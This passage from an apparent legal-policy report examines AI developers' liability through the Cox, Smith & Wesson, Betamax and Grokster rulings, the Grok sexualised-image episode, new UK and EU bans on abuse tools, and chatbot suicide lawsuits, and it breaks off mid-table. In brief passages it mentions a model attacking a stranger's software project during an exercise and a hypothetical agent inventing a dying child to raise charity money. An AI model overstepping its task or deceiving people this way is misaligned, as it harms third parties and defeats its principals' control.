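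Two years later the gun makers also won, even though guns are plainly dangerous. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that they had taken part in unlawful sales. SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* records a 9–0 vote against Mexico on 5 June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer whose lawbreaking it fails to prevent, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

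The Court accepted that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. The manufacturers also had not treated those dealers better than honest ones. Knowing that a product, even a gun, will do harm somewhere was therefore not enough to make its manufacturer liable.

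### Cox and the limits of knowledge

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings had ended 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion in damages for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. The appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had supplied a service to people it knew would infringe.

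The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning on 25 March in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a supplier is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement, as in Grokster, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says this upends decades of rulings in which lower courts had accepted knowledge as a basis for liability.

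Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the proof to those two routes. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who announces that his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, under which someone who is certain of the result can count as intending it, like a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody. She thought Cox was not liable even under this test, because it knew which connection someone had misused but not who had done it, since a household or a whole university might share one connection.

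As her example shows, the main drawback of the majority's rule is that a supplier gains little legally by acting on what it knows. The advantage is that suppliers can tell in advance what will make them liable.

Copyright owners can also sue for vicarious liability, which applies to someone who profits from infringement and has the right to stop it but declines to. The appeals court had rejected this claim because Cox earned nothing directly from the piracy, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case.

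In these decisions, judges condemn a product itself only when it has almost no lawful use. Otherwise they examine the maker's conduct, such as what it advertised, which customers it pursued and whether it gave a wrongdoer special help. The Cox ruling covers only copyright, but the rulings on terrorism and guns draw on general principles of aiding and abetting. Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh* therefore predicts that the terrorism case will influence many other areas of law. But Justice Jackson wrote in that case that the same principles do not necessarily carry over to other contexts.

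### How the test differs from the rule on weapons

The American test resembles the lenient threshold for weapons, under which one lawful use saves a weapon from being indiscriminate by nature. It is slightly stricter because the lawful use has to be substantial. An inaccurate rocket that someone could lawfully fire at warships in an empty sea would pass the lenient threshold, but a judge applying the Betamax ruling would ask whether anybody was likely to buy it for that purpose. The American test is much less strict than the ICRC's, which requires a weapon to be capable of lawful use in all its normal circumstances, since Breyer would have protected software whose users mostly broke the law.

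The law of war and American secondary liability also both use a product's character as evidence of intent. The judges in The Hague inferred from the Orkan rocket's inaccuracy that Milan Martić had meant to attack civilians. An American judge can infer that a seller intended infringement if the device has no other use. But the law of war also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, regardless of intent, and secondary liability has no equivalent rule.

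The American cases answer only one of the three questions this report asks about each technology, the one about lawful normal uses. The Betamax's aim was never in doubt, because it recorded the channel its owner chose. Secondary liability also requires that someone else committed a wrong. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, the people running the exercise had not asked for an attack, so there may have been no wrongdoer for Anthropic to assist. A victim would then need a direct claim against the operator or the developer.

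There is a good reason not to apply the Betamax rule to every kind of harm. Stevens was weighing a studio's income against the public's access to a useful machine, and damages can make up for lost income. Protecting the seller would be much harder to justify if the product helped a few users make a pathogen, even if millions of others used it to study for exams. The remark about "dangerous wares" leaves judges some room to treat such a product differently, though the gun case suggests they would still want evidence about a particular buyer or crime.

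### Applying the test to a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model easily passes the part of the test that concerns the product, because nobody could plausibly claim that it is useful only for infringement or only for fraud.

This protects the original model better than it protects everything built from it. Ginsburg complained that the lower courts had confused the uses of Grokster's software with the uses of file sharing in general. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model further on fraudulent letters and sells the result to fraudsters could not defend itself by arguing that the original model helps with homework. The judge would have to examine the configured system that the company sold. For some products, legislators have gone further and passed laws against tools made for abuse.

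For an ordinary developer, the outcome would depend on its conduct. An advertisement inviting people to generate free copies of their favourite novels would be strong evidence of inducement, and so would internal messages welcoming customers whom a stricter competitor had banned. Training a model to refuse such requests would be evidence against it. A developer isn't liable just for lacking safeguards, but Souter's opinion allows a judge to count their absence against a company that has also promoted misuse.

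In a 2024 filing in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft compared language models to the VCR. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the claim of contributory infringement go ahead because the newspaper had plausibly alleged that the companies knew or had reason to know that users were infringing. Under the Cox ruling, which came almost a year later, such knowledge would no longer be enough. The law firm Knobbe Martens says in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling may affect generative AI services, among others.

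Developers who host their models know far more about misuse than Cox did. Cox could see that somebody had misused a connection, whereas a hosted model's logs can show the request, the answer and the account. Under the Cox majority's rule, this makes no difference to contributory infringement, but it could matter a great deal in a case about violence or fraud. If a developer's staff read a conversation in which a customer planned a particular attack, and they kept helping him, a victim could show that the developer had knowingly helped with that attack. The family in the nightclub case could name the attack but could not show knowing help with it, and Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale. Hosting also gives a developer the power to stop a user. Vicarious liability requires both that power and a direct profit from the infringement, which would be harder to prove if customers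 pay the same subscription whatever they ask for.

A designer can be morally at fault without being legally liable. The designer in the earlier example was morally at fault for refusing to pay for a safeguard that would prevent five times its cost in harm. If the harm were copyright infringement, that refusal would not make the designer liable under Cox, even if an internal memo contained the calculation.

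### A recorder copies, but a model composes

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a model's developer resembles a ghostwriter more than a seller of typewriters. A Betamax recorded broadcast programmes that its owner chose, and Sony did not supply them. A model writes the text itself, on the developer's computers if the developer hosts it. A person who types two lines asking for a letter from a bank may get back 300 persuasive words that he could not have written.

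The objection has support in the Betamax opinion itself. The studios had relied on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 case in which the Court held a film company liable for making an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* and selling it to distributors, who arranged screenings. Stevens distinguished that case partly because the film company had "supplied the work itself", whereas Sony supplied only equipment. He also noted that Sony's only contact with Betamax users was at the moment of sale. A hosted model, by contrast, supplies words or pictures, and its developer is involved every time somebody uses it.

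The terrorism ruling is open to a similar challenge because it depended heavily on the idea that the platforms were passive once their algorithms were running. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the Court for treating the companies' conduct as a mere failure to act. Even if the Court was right, the platforms were passing on videos that other people had made, whereas a model that writes a recruitment leaflet produces something new.

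The answer matters because the limits on secondary liability protect a company only when someone else is the wrongdoer. Direct copyright infringement requires no intent, so the Cox ruling would not help a developer if a judge decided that the developer itself had made an infringing copy.

The developer's best reply is that composing a text is different from deciding what it is for. The user chose to defraud a bank's customers, and the model processed his request in the same way as an honest one. Nobody at the company selected him, read his request or wanted the letter written. Many tools also help users produce things they could not produce alone, as a synthesiser does for someone who cannot play the violin. A company that runs a copying machine is not always responsible for the copies, either. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that cable customers, not their provider, made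 the copies when they recorded programmes on the provider's central computers. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court held that Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television through thousands of small antennas, was itself performing the programmes, even though each stream began only when a subscriber asked for it.

The reply is convincing when the user knows what he wants and the model only words it, but it is weaker the more the model contributes. Someone who pastes in a fraudulent letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected is using the model much like a typewriter. But if a user asks an agent to raise money for a charity and it invents a dying child to do so, the user did not choose the fraud. The reply does not apply to this second case, because it depends on the user having decided to do wrong.

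The objection therefore shows that a developer cannot always describe itself as a mere supplier, but not that a model is unlawful by its nature, since composing text has as many honest uses as recording television. A developer has the strongest claim to be a mere supplier when it publishes a model for others to run, because its contact with most users ends at the download, much as Sony's ended at the sale. The claim is weakest for a company whose own agent selected the harmful act while carrying out a harmless task.

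## Grok's sexual images and laws against tools made for abuse

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that also runs inside his social network, X. On 29 December 2025 X added a feature for altering photographs with Grok, and many users used it to undress women and children in pictures. Musk's companies were far more involved than Sony had been with the Betamax, because they ran both the model that made these images and the site that published them. In 2026 Britain and the European Union passed laws against AI tools for making such images, and both had to distinguish tools made for abuse from ordinary tools that people misuse.

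### What Grok produced and how X responded

Users asked Grok's account on X to take the clothes off people in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the fullest count, using a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million such images in 11 days. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026)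 reports the group's estimate that 23,000 of these showed children.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1 per cent. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A larger problem is that "sexualised" covers people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudity, so the count doesn't show how many of the images the new laws would forbid.

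X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Star reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images after the 9 January change. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform.

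The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and that France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened against X on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. By then it had not issued a provisional finding or a fine. A finding against X would concern how X runs its platform, not whether Grok is an unlawful tool.

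Grok's image feature was easy to aim by the standards of the law of war. Each user chose a victim, and Grok altered only that person's picture. Its effects were harder to limit, since anyone could copy a public post. About 1.6 million of the images were not sexualised, which would surely count as substantial lawful use under the Betamax ruling. The fault was that so little prevented Grok from fulfilling requests to undress people, and none of the three questions directly addresses that.

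### Britain's two offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" them. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers a file of model weights as well as a website. The images need not show a real child. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but the offence was not yet in force in July 2026.

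People who possess such a tool have a defence if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People who possess or supply one also have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence is available to the person who made it. Further defences cover the intelligence agencies, Ofcom, and work to prevent or investigate crime.

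Section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creates a separate offence for nudification tools, which create fake intimate images of people. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. Nobody may make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant did so, so a developer can't avoid liability by saying that it privately intended something else. The developer has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop the tool creating such images without the subject's consent. Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence under this section.

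These laws complicate safety testing, because a tester who gets a model to produce a child abuse image may have committed a crime by making it. In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies to run such tests. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily an abuser could do the same also risks committing the offence on image generators, because that means adapting a tool for making abuse images. The defence for preventing crime may cover this work, but it doesn't mention research.

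### The European ban

The Next Web reports that on 11 March 2026 the European Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing child abuse material or explicit deepfakes. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two practices to those prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act. Both bans have applied since 2 December.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, recordings or similar content showing the intimate parts of a real person who can be identified, or showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban does not apply if the person has freely given "specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to make it, as in a criminal investigation.

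A new paragraph, 1a, then limits the ban. A company may not put a system on the market or into service if either of these conditions holds:

- producing the forbidden material is the system's "intended purpose";
- the system's design, training or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

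Organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of producing such material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The regulation's preamble lists safeguards a company might use, such as refusal training, filters and cleaned training data. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A stricter standard would be impossible to meet at Grok's scale. At a rate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, a filter that stopped 99 per cent would still let through about 2,700 a day, and one that stopped 99.9 per cent about 270.

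The preamble also excludes partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. This ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures that users requested, even if the pictures distressed the women in them.

### How the rules treat three kinds of model

The table shows how each rule treats whoever supplies the model.

| Model | UK offence on child abuse image generators | UK offence on nudification tools | EU ban |
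|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for abuse | Offence | Offence | Banned because of its intended purpose |
| General-purpose, with working safeguards | No offence | Probably no offence, and a defence if it took all reasonable steps | Allowed |
| General-purpose, without reasonable safeguards | Probably no offence | Depends on the circumstances, with no defence | Banned if abusive images are a foreseeable and reproducible result |

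The British Act clearly covers a model fine-tuned for abuse, because whoever retrained it has "adapted" it, even if the original model drew only landscapes and portraits. A small file that someone adds to a general model to make it produce abuse images should count too, because the offence includes things that facilitate their creation. The retraining by itself makes only the retrainer guilty, because the original developer did not adapt the model for abuse.

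Supplying a general-purpose model with working safeguards is lawful under all three rules. A person who gets past the safeguards may still commit an offence, and an organisation that does so to make the forbidden images breaks the EU ban.

### Whether missing safeguards can make a tool unlawful

The EU ban covers an image editor that its developer made for honest purposes if the editor readily undresses real people and has no adequate protection against this. In the briefing *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss also interprets the ban as covering general-purpose AI as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. The ban in effect applies to the system as configured, because the developer can take its product out of the prohibited class by adding safeguards, some of which need no change to the model's weights.

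Missing safeguards matter less for the British offence on child abuse image generators, because leaving out a filter doesn't change what the developer made the model for. However, the Act doesn't require abuse to be the tool's main purpose. A developer that deliberately trained a general model to produce abuse images as one feature among hundreds could hardly defend itself by pointing to the other features.

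The nudification offence falls between these two. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would think the developer supplied the thing as a generator of fake intimate images before the question of reasonable steps arises. The lack of a filter can't by itself prove this, but it is among "all the circumstances" that a jury may consider. It would count for more alongside an advertisement for undressing celebrities or a button that removes clothes. American judges treated missing filters similarly when they looked for evidence that Grokster had induced infringement.

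Grok's image feature would probably have broken the EU ban if the ban had applied in early January. Users repeatedly got the same kind of result by typing a short request, with no technical modification. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) says they generated thousands of nude images, including some of minors, so the images went beyond bikinis. X added its technical restrictions 16 days after launching the feature, which suggests it could have included them from the start. The British offence is harder to apply to the same facts, because xAI could argue that a reasonable person would see the feature as a general photo editor.

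If a filter can make a tool lawful, the tool may never have been harmful "by nature". The EU's second condition works more like a product safety standard. It restrains the supplier, whereas the customary rule on weapons mainly restrains the user, so a photographer who retouches landscapes with an image system that lacks safeguards breaks no rule. Ordinary conditions matter under both rules. Judging "reasonably foreseeable misuse" requires predicting how people will really use the product, much as the ICRC's test does for weapons.

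### The older offence for hacking tools

Lawmakers faced the same problem with hacking software. Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for the crimes of breaking into computer systems, damaging them or intercepting their data. The maker or distributor must also intend somebody to use the tool for one of these crimes. The article expressly spares authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, and lets states opt out of most of its requirements.

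According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that purpose. They also rejected covering every tool, including lawful ones, because guilt would then depend on intent alone. They expected the compromise to exclude most dual-use tools.

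When Germany passed its own version in 2007, security researchers feared that it would criminalise the programs they used to test networks. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the law because it covered only programs that someone had written or altered for a criminal purpose, not every program that criminals could use. Britain has a broader offence, which includes supplying a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, whatever its designer intended.

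The 2026 laws protect dual-use tools less than the Budapest Convention does. The British offence on child abuse image generators omits the word "primarily", and a supplier who didn't know what the tool was has to prove that they didn't know. The EU's second condition doesn't require a bad purpose. There is a good reason to be stricter about child abuse images. A program that breaks into networks is useful to the people who defend them, but hardly anybody outside law enforcement and safety testing has a legitimate need for a tool that makes such images.

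The reason is weaker for intimate images of adults, which are lawful if the subject consents. Under the regulation's preamble, companies should therefore distribute tools intended for such images in a way that lets them reliably collect and demonstrate consent. A general chatbot usually can't determine whether the person in a photograph consented, so its developer will probably block images of consenting adults too. Those adults lose something, but far less than network defenders would lose if developers removed every hacking skill from a model.

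### Complaints that the laws reach too little

5Rights, a children's rights organisation that campaigned for the EU ban, welcomed it but said gaps remained. One gap, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), is that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. Britain's offences are stricter in this respect, because they cover what British nationals and companies do abroad.

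Enforcement is also weak. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

The AI Act's definitions leave two further gaps. Its rules for users exclude people acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is a matter for national criminal law. This is sensible, since police and courts are better placed than a product regulator to handle such cases. The second gap is more serious. The ban applies to AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. Someone who publishes only a model's weights, with no interface, could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, although the preamble clearly expects it to cover some open-source releases.

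### Complaints that they threaten ordinary models and research

Some governments worried about the effect on companies with no interest in such images. In comments the Council of the EU collected during the negotiations, Finland objected that adding prohibited practices would reduce predictability and delay the rest of the bill. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but says lawmakers rushed the ban and should have used the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

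The wording gives developers some reason to worry. They must work out what counts as "reasonable and adequate", and the state of the art they must match keeps changing. The Commission had published only draft guidelines when the ban took effect, and its consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore face very large fines for at least five weeks before the guidelines are final. Britain's test of "all reasonable steps" is stricter, because a developer that skipped one reasonable step could lose its defence even if it took all the others.

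According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, and its limits on free expression are narrow because they spare cartoons and pictures of unidentifiable people. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, negotiators added the exception for effective safeguards to spare general-purpose models. A developer that already filters requests for banned images and acts on complaints should have little to change. The burden will probably fall hardest on small developers, who need much the same filters as large ones but have less money to build and test them.

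The preamble gives legitimate red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an example of what the exception for child abuse material allows. But that exception depends on each country's criminal law, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another. A British-style scheme of authorised testers would give researchers more certainty, though it would exclude anyone the government had not approved.

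## Chatbot deaths and product liability

Prosecutors and regulators enforce the 2026 laws on abusive image tools. People injured by an AI product can also sue its maker, and in the United States several families have done so after a relative who used a chatbot died by suicide. They rely mainly on product liability, the branch of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. Unlike plaintiffs in a secondary liability case, they allege a defect in the company's own product.

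SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Traynor argued that a manufacturer can anticipate dangers the public cannot and can insure against them, while an injury may ruin the injured person.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

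Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters run by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he became addicted to the app, that characters from *Game of Thrones* exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him, and that many characters insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and up.

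In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the lawsuit go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

The defendants argued that product liability didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She counted four complaints as being about design: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Earlier judges had drawn a similar distinction. A Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that it had distracted a driver, but other courts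 had refused to treat the ideas in a violent video game as a product.

The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft, because a chatbot's mannerisms consist of words. When a character types "Uhm" to seem nervous, the word is both a design feature and an expression. A lawyer can turn nearly any complaint about a model's words into one about its design by objecting to the training that made those words likely. If judges always accept this argument, hardly any of a model's words will be protected as expression, but if they never accept it, product liability won't cover training, which is the most important design decision a developer makes.

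Conway also said she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, but in her view they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She left the question open for later in the case.

Conway's ruling on Google matters most for companies that supply a general-purpose model to other businesses. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed, but said that merely using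 technology similar to what Google had published would not have made Google a component supplier. The rule treats the model and the configured system separately, but a developer that helps build the system can be liable for both.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will matter. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems an approach developed for social media. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University (2026), so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

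No jury will now decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News adds that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available.

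### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from people close to him. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent.

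OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, since its terms required parental consent for minors and barred users from bypassing safeguards or seeking help to harm themselves.

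The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked as intended. It also suggests the system had detected a serious and continuing danger, which helps the parents argue that a stronger response was feasible. The full transcripts should show which reading is better. OpenAI (2025) says it submitted them to the court under seal and that the family chose to keep only a selected portion sealed.

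On 3 February 2026 a California judge ordered the coordination of Raine and 11 other lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, five of which concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

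OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a software-based service. Whether it is one was still undecided in May, when The National Law Review published *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google made a related argument that month in a different suicide case, saying that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

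Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court while a separate lawsuit over the deaths was under way in California state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The federal and state courts can now both consider that question, and they may answer it differently.

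The mother's death also raises a different issue from Adam Raine's, because a chatbot user killed her and she was not relying on the chatbot herself. Product liability can cover her too. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended it to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A state can win on that charge even if ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, because the charge concerns what OpenAI told customers.

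### How courts decide that a design is defective

A design defect is present in every copy of a product, unlike a flaw in a single item, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a cracked neck. Most complaints about a model's behaviour concern its design, since every user of a given version gets the same weights.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff must therefore describe a safer design. For a chatbot, that design might end role-play or alert a parent when a user mentions suicide.

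Many states also use an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California lets plaintiffs use either approach, but it limits the consumer test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. If a plaintiff in California instead shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

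Consumer expectations are an unstable standard for a new technology. Most people know that chatbots get facts wrong, but few would expect one to encourage a teenager's suicide. As such cases become well known, consumers may expect less of chatbots, and the same behaviour could then pass a test based on their expectations. Comparing the chatbot's design with a safer one avoids this problem.

Under either test, the maker has to allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee. Car makers, for example, must design for crashes even though they don't intend them. OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use is therefore weak, because it is predictable that a distressed teenager would ignore them. Its defence in another lawsuit is stronger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the man accused of a mass shooting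 at Florida State University was planning. A company needs to know something about a particular person before it can warn the police, whereas it only needs to foresee a kind of misuse to design a safer product.

### What a safeguard would have to prevent

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's chatbot contributes to 40 serious injuries a year, which a court values at $5 million each, or $200 million in all. The company could add a detector that recognises users in crisis and moves them to a more cautious version of the model. The detector would cost $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to users it flags by mistake, and would prevent 30 per cent of the injuries.

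The detector would prevent 12 injuries valued at a total of $60 million, three times its cost, so a court would probably find the design without it defective. The detector would be worth adding if the chatbot contributed to at least 14 injuries a year.

The company could also have trained staff read every flagged conversation. If this cost another $90 million and prevented eight more injuries, with harm totaling $40 million, the law would probably not require it. A company with the detector but no staff review would then have a reasonable design, even though 28 people a year would still be injured.

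Besides proving the defect, each plaintiff would have to show that the detector would more likely than not have made a difference in their own case. The detector prevents only 30 per cent of the injuries, so a court that knew nothing else about a victim would have to conclude that it probably would not have helped. The company's logs could make causation easier to prove than it is for most products, because an expert could run the detector on the victim's actual messages and see whether and when it was triggered. It is much harder to establish what the person would have done afterwards.

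### Condemning a whole category of product

A plaintiff normally has to propose a better design, but comment e to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* describes an exception. Some courts have suggested that a product can be so dangerous and of so little use that its maker should be liable even if no better design exists. The comment's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. This is the closest product liability comes to "indiscriminate by nature", because the court condemns the kind of product and no change to the design would avoid liability.

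Courts rarely go this far. The *Restatement* advises against it for common products such as alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools. But in 1985 Maryland's highest court held that makers of "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns, could be strictly liable for shootings. It thought such guns were too inaccurate and unreliable for lawful uses such as sport or self-defence. That reasoning is close to this report's questions about aim and lawful normal uses. Maryland's legislature overturned the ruling three years later.

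A general-purpose model is a very poor candidate for the exception because it is useful for so many things. A court would have more reason to condemn a narrower product, but the result would depend on how the court describes that product. Under comment e, if buyers want a toy gun precisely because it fires hard pellets, one that fires soft pellets is no substitute, so no alternative design exists. Character.AI could likewise argue that a companion that doesn't act human is no substitute for one that does. A judge who accepted this argument would have to decide whether human-like companions for children are worth having at all. Most judges will prefer to reject it and require a less human design, which leaves decisions about entire products to legislatures.

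### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, so a company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for a judge to weigh, not all of which have to be present. The table shows how they apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

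| Factor | Training the model | Deploying it to the public |
|---|---|---|
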